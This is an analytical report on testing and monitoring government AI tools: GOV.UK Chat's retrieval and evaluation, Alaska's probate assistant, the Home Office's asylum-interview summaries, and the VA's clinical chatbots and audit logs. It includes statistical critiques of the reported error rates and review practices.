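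The 14-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each figure came from only 200 graded answers, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. The cause is less clear. GDS doesn't state which questions produced either figure, and app users may ask easier questions than people running businesses. GDS credits both its data scientists and better models, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. To find out, GDS would have to run the old system with the new model on the same questions.

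According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the automated grading includes LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model grades another's answers. This makes it easy to retest after every change, which Alaska's team couldn't do. But the grader can also be wrong, possibly in the same way as the model it grades. The posts don't report how often the automated grades agree with the experts' grades.

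During the web pilot, GDS noticed that some people got no answer because Chat could not confidently answer their questions as phrased. GDS then had Chat ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, and now reports that Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions. GDS gives no earlier rate, so the effect of this change is unknown. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, Chat answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90).

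Satisfaction barely changed between 2023 and the app pilot. The later figure appears to rest on 45 survey responses, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so a real change could easily have gone undetected. Government Digital Service also counted 508 attempts in the two later pilots to trick Chat into inappropriate or harmful answers. It reports that its safeguards stopped them all, but the count includes only detected attempts.

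GDS opened Chat to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026 and planned to start testing it across the website later in the year (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

### From a web page to an answer

Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* cites frequent changes to GOV.UK's content as the reason for preferring retrieval to fine-tuning. With retrieval, an edited page can reach users without anyone retraining a model.

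Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. GDS filters its pages by metadata, the labels attached to each page, to favour current and authoritative guidance and keep out pages with personal information. It then splits each page into coherent sections and keeps the headings above each one, because a sentence such as "you have 14 days to reply" is useless without the heading that identifies the letter.

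The software then indexes the passages. An embedding model, a program that converts text into a list of numbers, processes each passage so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GDS chose Amazon's Titan model for this. When a question arrives, the same program converts it too, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are closest. The usual measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *p* is cosine similarity,

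(*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|).

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line cancels out differences in their overall size. A score near 1 indicates closely related texts, and a score near 0 unrelated ones. The search can therefore match "my mom died" to a page about estates even if they share no words.

A passage can be close in meaning and still be the wrong one to use, so GDS re-ranks the results with weights for each type of document. Suppose an old news story scores 0.82 and the current guidance 0.78. If news stories had a weight of 0.7 and guidance a weight of 1, the scores would become 0.57 and 0.78, and the guidance would come first. (GDS has described its weighting but not the numbers.)

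Finally, the software sends the best passages to the model with their headings and page descriptions. The system prompt includes an instruction to base the answer only on GOV.UK guidance. If GOV.UK doesn't fully answer the question, Chat gives a partial answer. One filter checks the question before the model runs and another checks the answer afterwards.

### Finding the step that failed

Question 41 on Alaska's long list is useful for tracing errors. The user's late mother lived in Dillingham, but the user lives in Anchorage and would find it easier to file the case there. The Alaska Court System's *Getting Started* tells people to file in the judicial district where the dead person lived at the time of death. To apply that rule, AVA also needs information on which district each town is in. If both are in the same district, the user may be able to file in Anchorage.

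If AVA gets this wrong, a tester should first search the court's pages for the facts the answer needs. If no page gives the districts, or the page is out of date, the documents need editing. If the pages are correct, the tester should check the log of passages the software gave the model. If the rule or the districts are missing from the log, the search found the wrong passages. If everything needed is there, the model used it incorrectly. Grading only the answer can't distinguish these faults, so it was useful that GDS's experts also graded the retrieved pages in 2023.

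Errors from outdated pages are easy to miss because the answer matches its source. America.gov, a US federal assistant launched in September 2026, made one about the hepatitis B shot for newborns, according to CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped recommending the shot for every newborn in December, but a federal judge paused that change in March. CBS News asked about the shot in three ways, and the assistant relied on the December page. A filter that compared its answers with that page would have passed them. The CDC could fix the problem by correcting the page or adding a notice about the court order. GDS's re-ranking favours current content, so GOV.UK Chat could make the same mistake if the newest page on a subject were not the one in force.

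Editing documents helps less when the search finds the wrong passage. Editors can sometimes fix this by writing a clearer heading or using the words that the public uses. If the search still ranks a similar page higher, someone has to change how the software splits pages, how it ranks them or how many passages it sends to the model. Adding pages can make the problem worse, because the software sends only a few passages and a new one can displace the right one.

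Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found a clear case of misreading when it tested five general-purpose chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. One question asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August Google's Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 and answered 12,210, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The subtraction was right, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. An editor could prevent this error by publishing the half-year total, but that would fix only one question. Fixing misreadings more generally means changing the prompt, the model or the filter that checks answers. The New York chatbot's answer that employers may take tips probably resulted from both a poorly chosen page and a misreading of it.

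More than one of these faults could have led AVA to invent a law school. Perhaps no page in the collection covered legal help and the model made up an answer, or perhaps the right page was available and the model did not use it. Adding a page on legal help might fix that one answer, but AVA could still invent things wherever another page was missing.

### Testing the same questions again

Fixing retrieval can also cause regressions. Suppose the Alaska court decides that AVA's passages are too long, so it splits its pages into shorter passages and runs all 91 questions before and after the change. These results are invented but typical of what it might find.

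| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 69 | 4 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 6 |

With shorter passages, AVA got 81 answers right, up from 73, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 89%. The change corrected 12 wrong answers but introduced four new errors. Staff should read those four answers, which may share a cause, before releasing the change. Shorter passages make a single definition easier to find, which helps with questions like "What is a tangible personal property list?" But "What are the steps in a probate case?" needs a whole list, and if the list is split into three passages, the search may return only part of it. Staff could keep most of the corrections and avoid many of the new errors by leaving lists whole.

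In a paired comparison like this, only the 16 changed answers count. If the new version were no better or worse overall, each of those answers would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then occur about 8% of the time. The result is promising but misses the usual 5% standard. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

AVA's short list would have been a much weaker check. If its 16 questions had been drawn at random from the 91, it would have had a 45% chance of missing all four broken answers. Even if the change broke no answers, it would have had to fix at least six of the 16 to meet the 5% standard.

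Some answers also flip between right and wrong when nobody has changed the assistant. Full Fact asked its five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and several of them dated England's last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. If AVA answered every question correctly 90% of the time, about eight answers would go from wrong to right and about eight from right to wrong between two runs of the same version. The court should therefore run the old version twice first, to see how many answers flip by chance.

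A team also has to decide in advance how far a correction may worsen other answers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) says it wanted each change to improve at least one of six criteria without compromising the others: keeping to the retrieved content, answering relevantly, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. That is a sensible rule, but a total can stay level while ten answers improve and ten get worse. The rise from 76% to 90% could mean that 14 in every hundred answers were fixed and none broken, or that 20 were fixed and six broken. GDS's posts don't give those counts.

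GDS also rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because Chat has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This rule keeps the test useful. In Alaska, LawDroid refined AVA after staff reviewed its answers to the test questions, and the team kept using those questions for quality control. If LawDroid adjusted individual answers, a good score on those questions would mainly show that old faults had not returned.

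Alaska will need to rerun its test questions whenever the model underlying AVA changes. Martin told NBC News that he expects to check AVA regularly and perhaps update the prompts or the model as developers release new models and retire old ones, but he did not describe a fixed procedure. Running the full list is safest while both the old and new models are available, because once the developer withdraws the old one, the court can compare the new answers only with those it has saved.

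## The UK Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarize transcripts of asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide whether applicants get protection. Very few people see the transcripts, and applicants never see the summaries. GOV.UK Chat and Alaska's AVA, by contrast, answer from published pages, so anyone can compare an answer with its source.

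### Two tools and their pilots

A person who claims asylum explains in an interview why she fears returning home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim may never have met her. A tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript. The other main body of evidence is the Home Office's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), finds and summarises these notes in response to a caseworker's question.

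The Home Office has reason to want asylum interviews read faster. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, commissioned from three barristers.

The Home Office tried both tools between May and December 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the design and main results.

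| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

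The department chose offices that were available and does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. If quicker readers got the tool, some of the time saved came from their speed. Participants also logged their own cases, so the recorded times depend on how accurately they did so.

APS reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and ACS followed in April 2026. Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office accesses through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), WIRED cited documents from the same group but described the model as GPT-4 from 2023. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office has publicly described the model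 only as "a Large Language Model".

### The 9% of summaries that specialists removed

During the ACS pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

The Home Office does not give the number of summaries, so outsiders cannot calculate a proper confidence interval for the 9% removal rate. If the 334 logged cases each had a summary that passed the check, the tool produced about 367 summaries and the specialists removed 33, which would give an interval of roughly 6% to 12%. With only 100 summaries, the interval would be about 3% to 15%. The estimate of 367 is itself a guess, because the log may include cases that went ahead without a summary.

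A count of summaries would still not show what was wrong with the 9%. The department does not separate false statements from omissions, describe how serious the faults were, or report whether two specialists reading the same summary agreed. Open Rights Group points out that the distribution of faults across nationalities, languages and complex cases is also unknown; the problem would be different if they were concentrated among applicants from a single country rather than spread evenly.

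The specialists' check also affects every other result of the pilot, because caseworkers saw only the summaries that passed it. Even so, 23% of the users who answered the survey were not fully confident in the information. The survey percentages for ACS are all consistent with 26 respondents, so this was probably six people. The margin of error gives a range of about 7% to 39%, which does not account for the 34 users in that phase who did not reply.

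The Home Office reports that the tool had no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers used Calibre, the department's quality assurance system, to examine a sample of decisions from both groups, and upheld a similar share in each. The department does not give the sample size. If the reviewers had examined every logged case, 334 in one group and 95 in the other, and upheld about 80% of them, the difference between the groups would still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The result therefore can't rule out a modest drop in quality.

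There is no error rate for APS. Users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. The barristers rightly object that the department measured confidence when it should have measured accuracy. A caseworker who has not opened the full note has little basis for judging what the summary left out.

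### Why omissions are harder to find

In an invented example, an applicant gives two different years for her arrest, then explains thirty pages later that she converted one date wrongly from her country's calendar. A summary that gives both years but omits the explanation makes her look unreliable, even though every sentence in it is true. The caseworker wouldn't know what to search for in the transcript, because the summary gives no sign that an explanation exists. If the summary instead gave the wrong month for her escape, the caseworker could search the transcript for "escape" and correct it.

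To find that omission, the caseworker must read the whole transcript and check that the summary includes everything important. Rereading the pages about the arrest would not be enough, because the explanation comes much later. Detecting some false statements also requires reading the whole transcript. To verify a statement such as "she did not report the attack to the police", the caseworker must check that no page of the interview contradicts it.

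Open Rights Group's legal opinion lists several ways a model can lose relevant material. It cites research in which models paid too much attention to the start and end of a long text and struggled with the middle. Other studies found that models have trouble with ambiguity and with meaning that a speaker only implies. These findings are about language models in general, so they help show where to look for faults in ACS, but not how often it has them. They suggest that an auditor should place test facts in the middle of long transcripts and include interviews where the important point is only implied.

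The pilot version of ACS made checking harder because it gave no references to the transcript. The Home Office says it left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said this was one reason the tool saved them little time. References would help a caseworker confirm what the summary includes, but not find what it leaves out. The barristers suggest a different tool, which would label the paragraphs of the transcript that mention, for example, torture. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, so the model couldn't misstate them, although it could still fail to label a paragraph.

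### How long a check takes

The 23-minute saving was 32% of the comparison group's time, so that group must have spent about 72 minutes on a transcript, and caseworkers with a summary about 49. A caseworker who receives a summary and then reads the transcript at the old pace saves no time and spends extra minutes on the summary. A second person who checks the summary from scratch needs the full 72 minutes, around three times what the tool saves.

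Checking only the statements in the summary would take less time. If a summary had 20 statements with page references and each took a minute to confirm, three of the 23 minutes saved would remain, but the check would not find omissions. Alternatively, a specialist could fully check one summary in ten, which would take an average of about seven minutes per case. This would keep most of the saving and give the department a usable error rate, but it would not protect the nine applicants whose summaries were not checked.

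The barristers conclude that caseworkers either read everything, in which case the tool saves no time, or rely on the summary to a material extent. Illingworth makes the same argument more bluntly. The dilemma is serious, but they do not rule out that the summary helps caseworkers read everything faster. People often read a long document faster when they already know its outline, and interviewees in the pilot described the summary as a refresher that showed them the basis of the claim. The evaluation did not measure whether they read every page in 49 minutes with no loss of care or skimmed.

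An experiment could test whether caseworkers overlook facts that are missing from the summaries. The Home Office could take closed cases, remove one important fact from some of the summaries, and ask caseworkers to decide the claims with the transcripts available. If those who received the shortened summaries mentioned the fact as often as the others, the faster reading that summaries allow would appear harmless. The department instead asked caseworkers whether the summary had influenced their decisions, and none of the interviewees thought it had. This is weak evidence, because caseworkers would not know if they had overlooked a fact.

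### What human review can correct

Human review corrects faults only when reviewers notice them. Suppose 15 in every 100 summaries contain a fault that matters. If caseworkers notice nine in ten of these faults, one or two cases in 100 remain at risk, and if they notice half, seven or eight do. The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers notice faults, so having a person read the summaries does not by itself show how safe the process is.

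Caseworkers' working conditions make it harder to assume that they will catch most errors in the summaries. The borders inspectorate found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the role. It also criticised a management focus on productivity and limited quality assurance, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, which covers immigration law. New caseworkers may benefit most from a summary, but they have the least experience of what a complete one should contain.

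A caseworker who finds a fault in a summary and decides the claim from the transcript corrects only that one output. To correct the system, somebody has to collect these faults. The department set up an inbox where caseworkers can report problems. Illingworth found from the department's replies to freedom of information requests that the inbox received seven reports in four months. The results of the department's own checks make it much more likely that caseworkers rarely reported bad summaries than that they met very few.

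### Monitoring since the rollout

In its evaluation, the Home Office had recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages. Members of Parliament asked in spring 2026 what had come of these recommendations. In *Asylum*, a written answer dated 13 April, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, stated that specialists were still testing APS. Caseworkers had been trained on it and had taken a general course called "AI for all", but there was no standard operating procedure. A week later, in reply to a question about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods.

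On 28 April, the day after ACS went live, Norris answered an MP's question about keeping inaccurate or incomplete summaries from caseworkers. He said arrangements for evaluating ACS and collecting feedback were still "being set out". He named no step that would stop a bad summary from reaching a caseworker. He relied on the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and on regular quality checks of whether they considered every document. Those checks examine the caseworker's decision and do not grade the summary.

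The department then began checking summaries. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 of them between April and July 2026. According to Illingworth's account of the department's figures, 139 passed the first review and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or raise a query go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that had been through it failed it.

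Those numbers leave 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed at first. If these were the queries, 64 summaries needed a second review and eight were still waiting for one. The final failure rate would then be between 15% and 19%, depending on the results for those eight. The 22% fairly measures how often a specialist failed a summary on first reading, but it probably overstates the share the department would finally reject.

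Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tool did not necessarily get worse. The specialists may have drawn harder cases or applied the standard more strictly, and the department may have changed the prompt. The definition of failure also changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new form has five criteria, and a summary fails if the specialist finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

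Illingworth rightly sees this as a gap, although a specialist could still reject a badly incomplete summary as not useful. For example, the summary for the applicant with two arrest dates could pass on both counts, because it is consistent with the transcript and gives a good idea of the claim. The Home Office could close the gap by treating a low relevance score as a failure and publishing the scores for all five criteria.

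Open Rights Group objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, but ACS had been live for just over three months, and some of those cases may not have had a summary. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the first-review rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points whether there were 5,000 summaries or 70,000, so the small share checked has little effect on its precision. But it does mean that almost every summary now reaches a caseworker without the expert reading that all of them had in the pilot. The pilot's reassuring results on decision quality therefore apply to a safer process than the one in use.

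Norris told Parliament in April that expert testing of APS continued, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had ceased, according to EIN. The same report cites Open Rights Group's finding that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staff turnover and many other factors affect those figures, so they don't prove that the tools waste time, but decisions overall have not yet become faster, despite the minutes saved in the pilots.

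### Whether applicants should see the summary

The Home Office says that people decide asylum claims with help from the tools. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". The department does not tell applicants about ACS because, it says, ACS is an extra aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. It could fairly add that caseworkers have always made notes for themselves, and that disputes over a working document would delay decisions for everyone.

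The barristers accept that a caseworker who properly considers all the source material has not failed to consider evidence, and that AI assistance is not in itself incompatible with the ban on returning people to torture. But they object to the safeguards. The law requires caseworkers to take everything material into account, and the barristers found no clear guidance or technical measure to ensure that caseworkers read the full source when a summary is available. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that caseworkers have no duty to verify a summary against its source. This is compatible with Norris's rule, since a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

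The barristers go further and argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI and to receive the summary. They also see likely breaches of data protection law, which includes a right to correct inaccurate personal data. This is advice to a campaigning client, and the material they discuss includes no court ruling on it. But the practical case for showing applicants the summary is much stronger than the case against. An applicant has access to the transcript and recording, and she knows which facts she considered important. She or her lawyer could notice a missing explanation in a one-page summary far faster than a specialist who has to read 50 pages first.

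Showing an applicant the summary would not catch every error. The summary would be in English, many applicants would need an interpreter or a lawyer, and some would not realise which facts matter in law. But the comparison with a caseworker's private notes is weak, because those notes affect the cases that caseworker decides, while a fault in the ACS prompt can affect applicants across the whole system.

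An applicant who is refused asylum and doesn't have the summary can still appeal and show that the decision overlooked something she said. But she can't show whether the caseworker missed it in the transcript or read only the summary. The appeal may therefore correct her case without revealing anything about ACS to the Home Office. The borders inspector could examine from inside the department how caseworkers use the summaries, and by late October 2026 was considering whether to do so, according to Bot Mutiny. The Home Office has also committed to publishing updated evaluations.

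### When the developer retires the model

An evaluation covers one version of a model, used with one prompt, one set of transcripts and one group of readers. When the developer retires that version, the agency has to switch to another, even if nobody has complained about the old one. The new model may leave out different facts from the same interview, so the old error rate may no longer apply.

The Home Office says that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction". Open Rights Group replies that Azure regularly updates and replaces model versions, so the tool's behaviour can change outside the department's control. Both can be true, because a model that does not learn from its users can still be replaced by a version that behaves differently.

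This may already have happened to the pilot's results. The Home Office did not name the model it tested, and OpenAI released GPT-4o only in May 2024, the month the first pilot began, so caseworkers may have started with an older model. If they did, the 9% figure comes partly from a system that was no longer in use by the rollout. In the April answers, Norris did not give a model version or a plan for testing a successor, so readers of the evaluation cannot tell how much of it still applies.

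Testing a replacement model from scratch requires many checks. If the current model's true failure rate is 15% and the department wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with the new one, it would need separate random samples of about 900 summaries from each model. Specialists checked 203 summaries in the first months of the rollout. At that pace, checking the new model's sample alone would take more than a year.

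As with Alaska's test questions, it takes less work to run both models on the same material before the old one is retired. Specialists should grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. If 8% of the transcripts had a good summary from the old model and a bad one from the new, and 3% had the reverse, about 340 transcripts would be enough to detect the change. The transcripts and the specialists' lists of important facts in each one would remain useful after the old model is retired, because they show what any summary of that interview should contain. They would need strict protection because of what people disclose in these interviews.

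The caseworkers also need testing again. In an informal test of four chatbots on health questions, Illingworth found that the factual errors had gone but the omissions remained. If ACS moved to a model with that pattern, caseworkers would see fewer obvious mistakes and might trust the summaries more, even though they could find the remaining faults only by reading the whole interview.

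## The US Department of Veterans Affairs and records that cannot be traced

The UK Home Office knows which asylum cases had a machine-written summary, so its specialists can reread them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, can't do the same with clinical notes that its staff draft with chatbots. A clinician copies the draft into the patient's record, where it looks like any other note.

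### What the inspectors looked at

VA approved two general-purpose chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patient information. To draft a note, a clinician pastes in clinical information, such as a visit transcript, and adds a prompt describing the note she wants. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its independent watchdog, began reviewing this practice in October 2025 and published one finding early. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum released on 15 January, warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides VA's care, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from these tools. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June.

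The inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and VA's technology office. They do not report interviewing clinicians about their use of the tools or comparing any AI-drafted note with the visit it described. They used Copilot Chat to go through transcripts and documents with prompts they had standardised and evaluated, and checked the output against the originals. VA had no routine for standardising and evaluating the prompts its clinicians used.

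The inspectors' most concrete evidence of clinical use came from an app in which staff share prompts. They classed 79 of its 135 prompts (59%) as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. This shows that staff had clinical work in mind, but it doesn't measure the clinical share of all chatbot use, because staff chose which prompts to upload and some prompts may have been used far more than others. VA has no way to measure how much clinical work staff do with the tools.

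Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), that number probably comes from adding the active users of two online discussion sites over 90 days (10,997 and 4,835). The total counts anyone active on both sites twice, and someone who discusses a chatbot may never use it on a patient's case.

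The OIG gives no error rate for either tool and no example of a patient being harmed. Its figures come from a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of hallucinations major, and an omission rate of 3.5%, with 17% of omissions major. A major hallucination is one that could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The rates appear to be per sentence, so the risk per note would be higher. If errors were independent, a 0.66% chance of a major hallucination in each sentence (1.5% × 44%) would put at least one in about 12% of 20-sentence notes. But the study didn't test VA's tools, and the OIG stresses that errors depend heavily on the prompt. The OIG's review is therefore good evidence about VA's controls, but not about how accurate the notes are.

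### Why the errors could not form a pattern

VHA staff record medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. It had no category for AI, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it.

Suppose summaries of patient histories written with a popular prompt tend to omit drug allergies that appear only in old letters. At three hospitals, a doctor relies on such a summary and prescribes a drug that the patient can't take. Each hospital's patient safety manager reports a medication error. The three reports are filed among many others, and nobody notices that the same prompt contributed to all three. The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that managers may file reports by outcome and leave out the chatbot's role. "It's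 very tricky," the official said. "We don't have the best answer yet."

Finding no mentions of a chatbot in the reports is weak evidence that the tools are safe. If chatbot errors caused 50 of a year's reports and each had a 2% chance of mentioning the chatbot, a search would find nothing 36% of the time. The OIG also doesn't give its search terms or the years it searched.

A category in the reporting system would let VA collect errors that somebody has already linked to AI. A label on each note would let it find all AI-drafted notes, including those nobody has complained about, and draw a random sample to audit. VA needs both to work out how often staff report errors in AI-drafted notes, because it has to count the reported errors and the notes.

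The lack of labels matters even more once somebody finds a fault. If VA learned that one prompt drops allergies, it could fix the prompt for later patients, but it couldn't find the faulty summaries already in patients' records to correct them. A clinician might later paste one of those summaries into a chatbot as source material, and the new summary would omit the allergy while matching its source.

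Text from a general-purpose chatbot is hard to label because the software can't tell whether a clinician will paste it into a medical record or an email. Either the clinician has to declare that she pasted it into a record, or the records software has to detect that she did. A yes-or-no label would also not distinguish a note that the chatbot wrote entirely from one whose grammar it corrected.

### What a usable log would hold

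An auditor can use a label to find the note, but also needs a log of how the note was produced to trace the cause of an error in it.

| Log entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Find the other notes from a version that turns out to be faulty |
| System prompt | Check whether a standing instruction, such as one to be brief, caused an omission |
| Input, including pasted documents | Compare the draft with its source and run the request again |
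| Retrieved text | Distinguish a bad search result from a good one that the model misread |
| Output | See what the model wrote before anyone changed it |
| Human edits and the signed note | Distinguish errors that the clinician caught from errors that reached the record |

Neither chatbot could search the web during the review, so the log would not have needed to include retrieved web pages. VHA has since reported that web search is switched on in Copilot Chat. The log would now have to store the text of retrieved pages, not just links, because a page can change after a clinician relies on it.

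The edits clinicians make to drafts would give VA its only direct evidence of whether human review works. If a draft gives a dose of 50 mg and the signed note gives 5 mg, the clinician probably caught an error. If clinicians sign nearly every draft unchanged within seconds, they are probably not checking much, although a very good tool would also leave them little to correct.

Such a log would be extremely sensitive. It would preserve remarks from the transcript that the clinician deliberately left out of the note, such as those about the patient's marriage. It would also create a second copy of medical information outside the record, and managers could use it to watch individual clinicians. If an outside vendor runs the tool, VA's access to the log depends on the contract.

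As a compromise, VA could keep the model version, the prompt and a link to the patient's record for every note, but the full text for only one session in 20. A fault that affected 100 notes would leave about five full examples, with less than a 1% chance of leaving none. A fault that affected ten notes would leave none 60% of the time, and if a patient disputed her note, VA would usually have nothing to check it against. VA could reduce that problem by keeping everything for a limited period and letting staff preserve the full text once anyone reports an error. The period would have to be much longer than the 30 days New York set for its chatbot, because an error in a medical record can go unnoticed until the patient next needs treatment.

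### The high-impact category

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on, among other things, human health and safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. An official who thinks a particular use is an exception has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

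For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects how people will really use it;
- write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
- monitor the AI for harm and for changes after deployment;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
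- offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the AI.

An agency with only black-box access still has to test the service. Vought tells agencies to query it and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk or block critical work.

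An agency could comply fully and still not produce the log described above. Vought asks agencies to make their monitoring traceable only "where possible", and an agency could meet that standard by running periodic tests, without storing what the model wrote about any particular patient.

### The scribe and the chatbots

VA classified another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so it had to test the scribe, assess its impact and monitor it. The scribe listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Most of the clinical prompts in the sharing app are for much the same job, and a clinician who pasted a transcript into VA GPT could get the same kind of document without any of those safeguards. According to the OIG, the scribe's protocols include a feedback loop and a means of detecting patterns.

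VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said in Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) that the clinician explains the scribe at the start of a visit and that the veteran can opt out at any time. One veteran said a nurse had asked him about it and he declined. Another said nobody had ever asked him, though it's unclear whether his clinicians used the scribe. EIN Presswire's *Ambient Scribe reimagines the VA clinic experience*, a promotional account, says that all of VA's primary care providers had access to the scribe by June 2026 and that they review and edit each draft before signing.

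The high-impact label doesn't show that the scribe's notes are accurate. In Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (2026), Slaven said VA continuously monitors its high-impact systems and discontinues any that it can't bring into compliance, but Jon Retzer of Disabled American Veterans said VA's public inventory includes little information about how it monitors systems after deployment or evaluates them over time. Another VA scribe, made by the company Abridge, has functions that are closer to treatment than writing up a visit is. It also recommends follow-up and orders, and VA deployed it at more than 75 medical centres in September 2026, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*.

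VA could argue that a note drafted after a visit isn't the basis for a decision, because the clinician has already decided what to do. By that reasoning, the 17 prompts for summarising care fit the high-impact definition better than the 56 for notes, since a doctor may read a summary before making a decision. The argument is reasonable, but VA can't easily rely on it after classifying the scribe as high-impact for doing the same job. The label applies to individual uses of the chatbots, so VA could test and monitor clinical notes and summaries without doing the same for routine emails. The inspectors made this distinction when they judged that their own use of Copilot Chat was not high-impact.

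There is also little sign that VA formally considered whether its chatbots were high-impact. Its 2025 inventory lists VA GPT, according to the news site MeriTalk, and has a separate category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA put none of its 367 uses in that category. VA apparently acted as if the presumption had never applied to the chatbots.

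### Search engines and responsible users

VA's leaders told the inspectors that the chatbots were like search engines and that responsibility lay with the people using them. One said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This agreed with VA's wider plans, as *Building the Future* (2025) had promised to expand access to general-purpose AI tools rapidly. It also agreed with part of M-25-21, in which Vought tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* also links VA's approach to M-25-21.

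The inspectors argued that the comparison was flawed because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while these tools turn their sources into new content, such as a note drafted from a transcript. They added that Vought's memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk.

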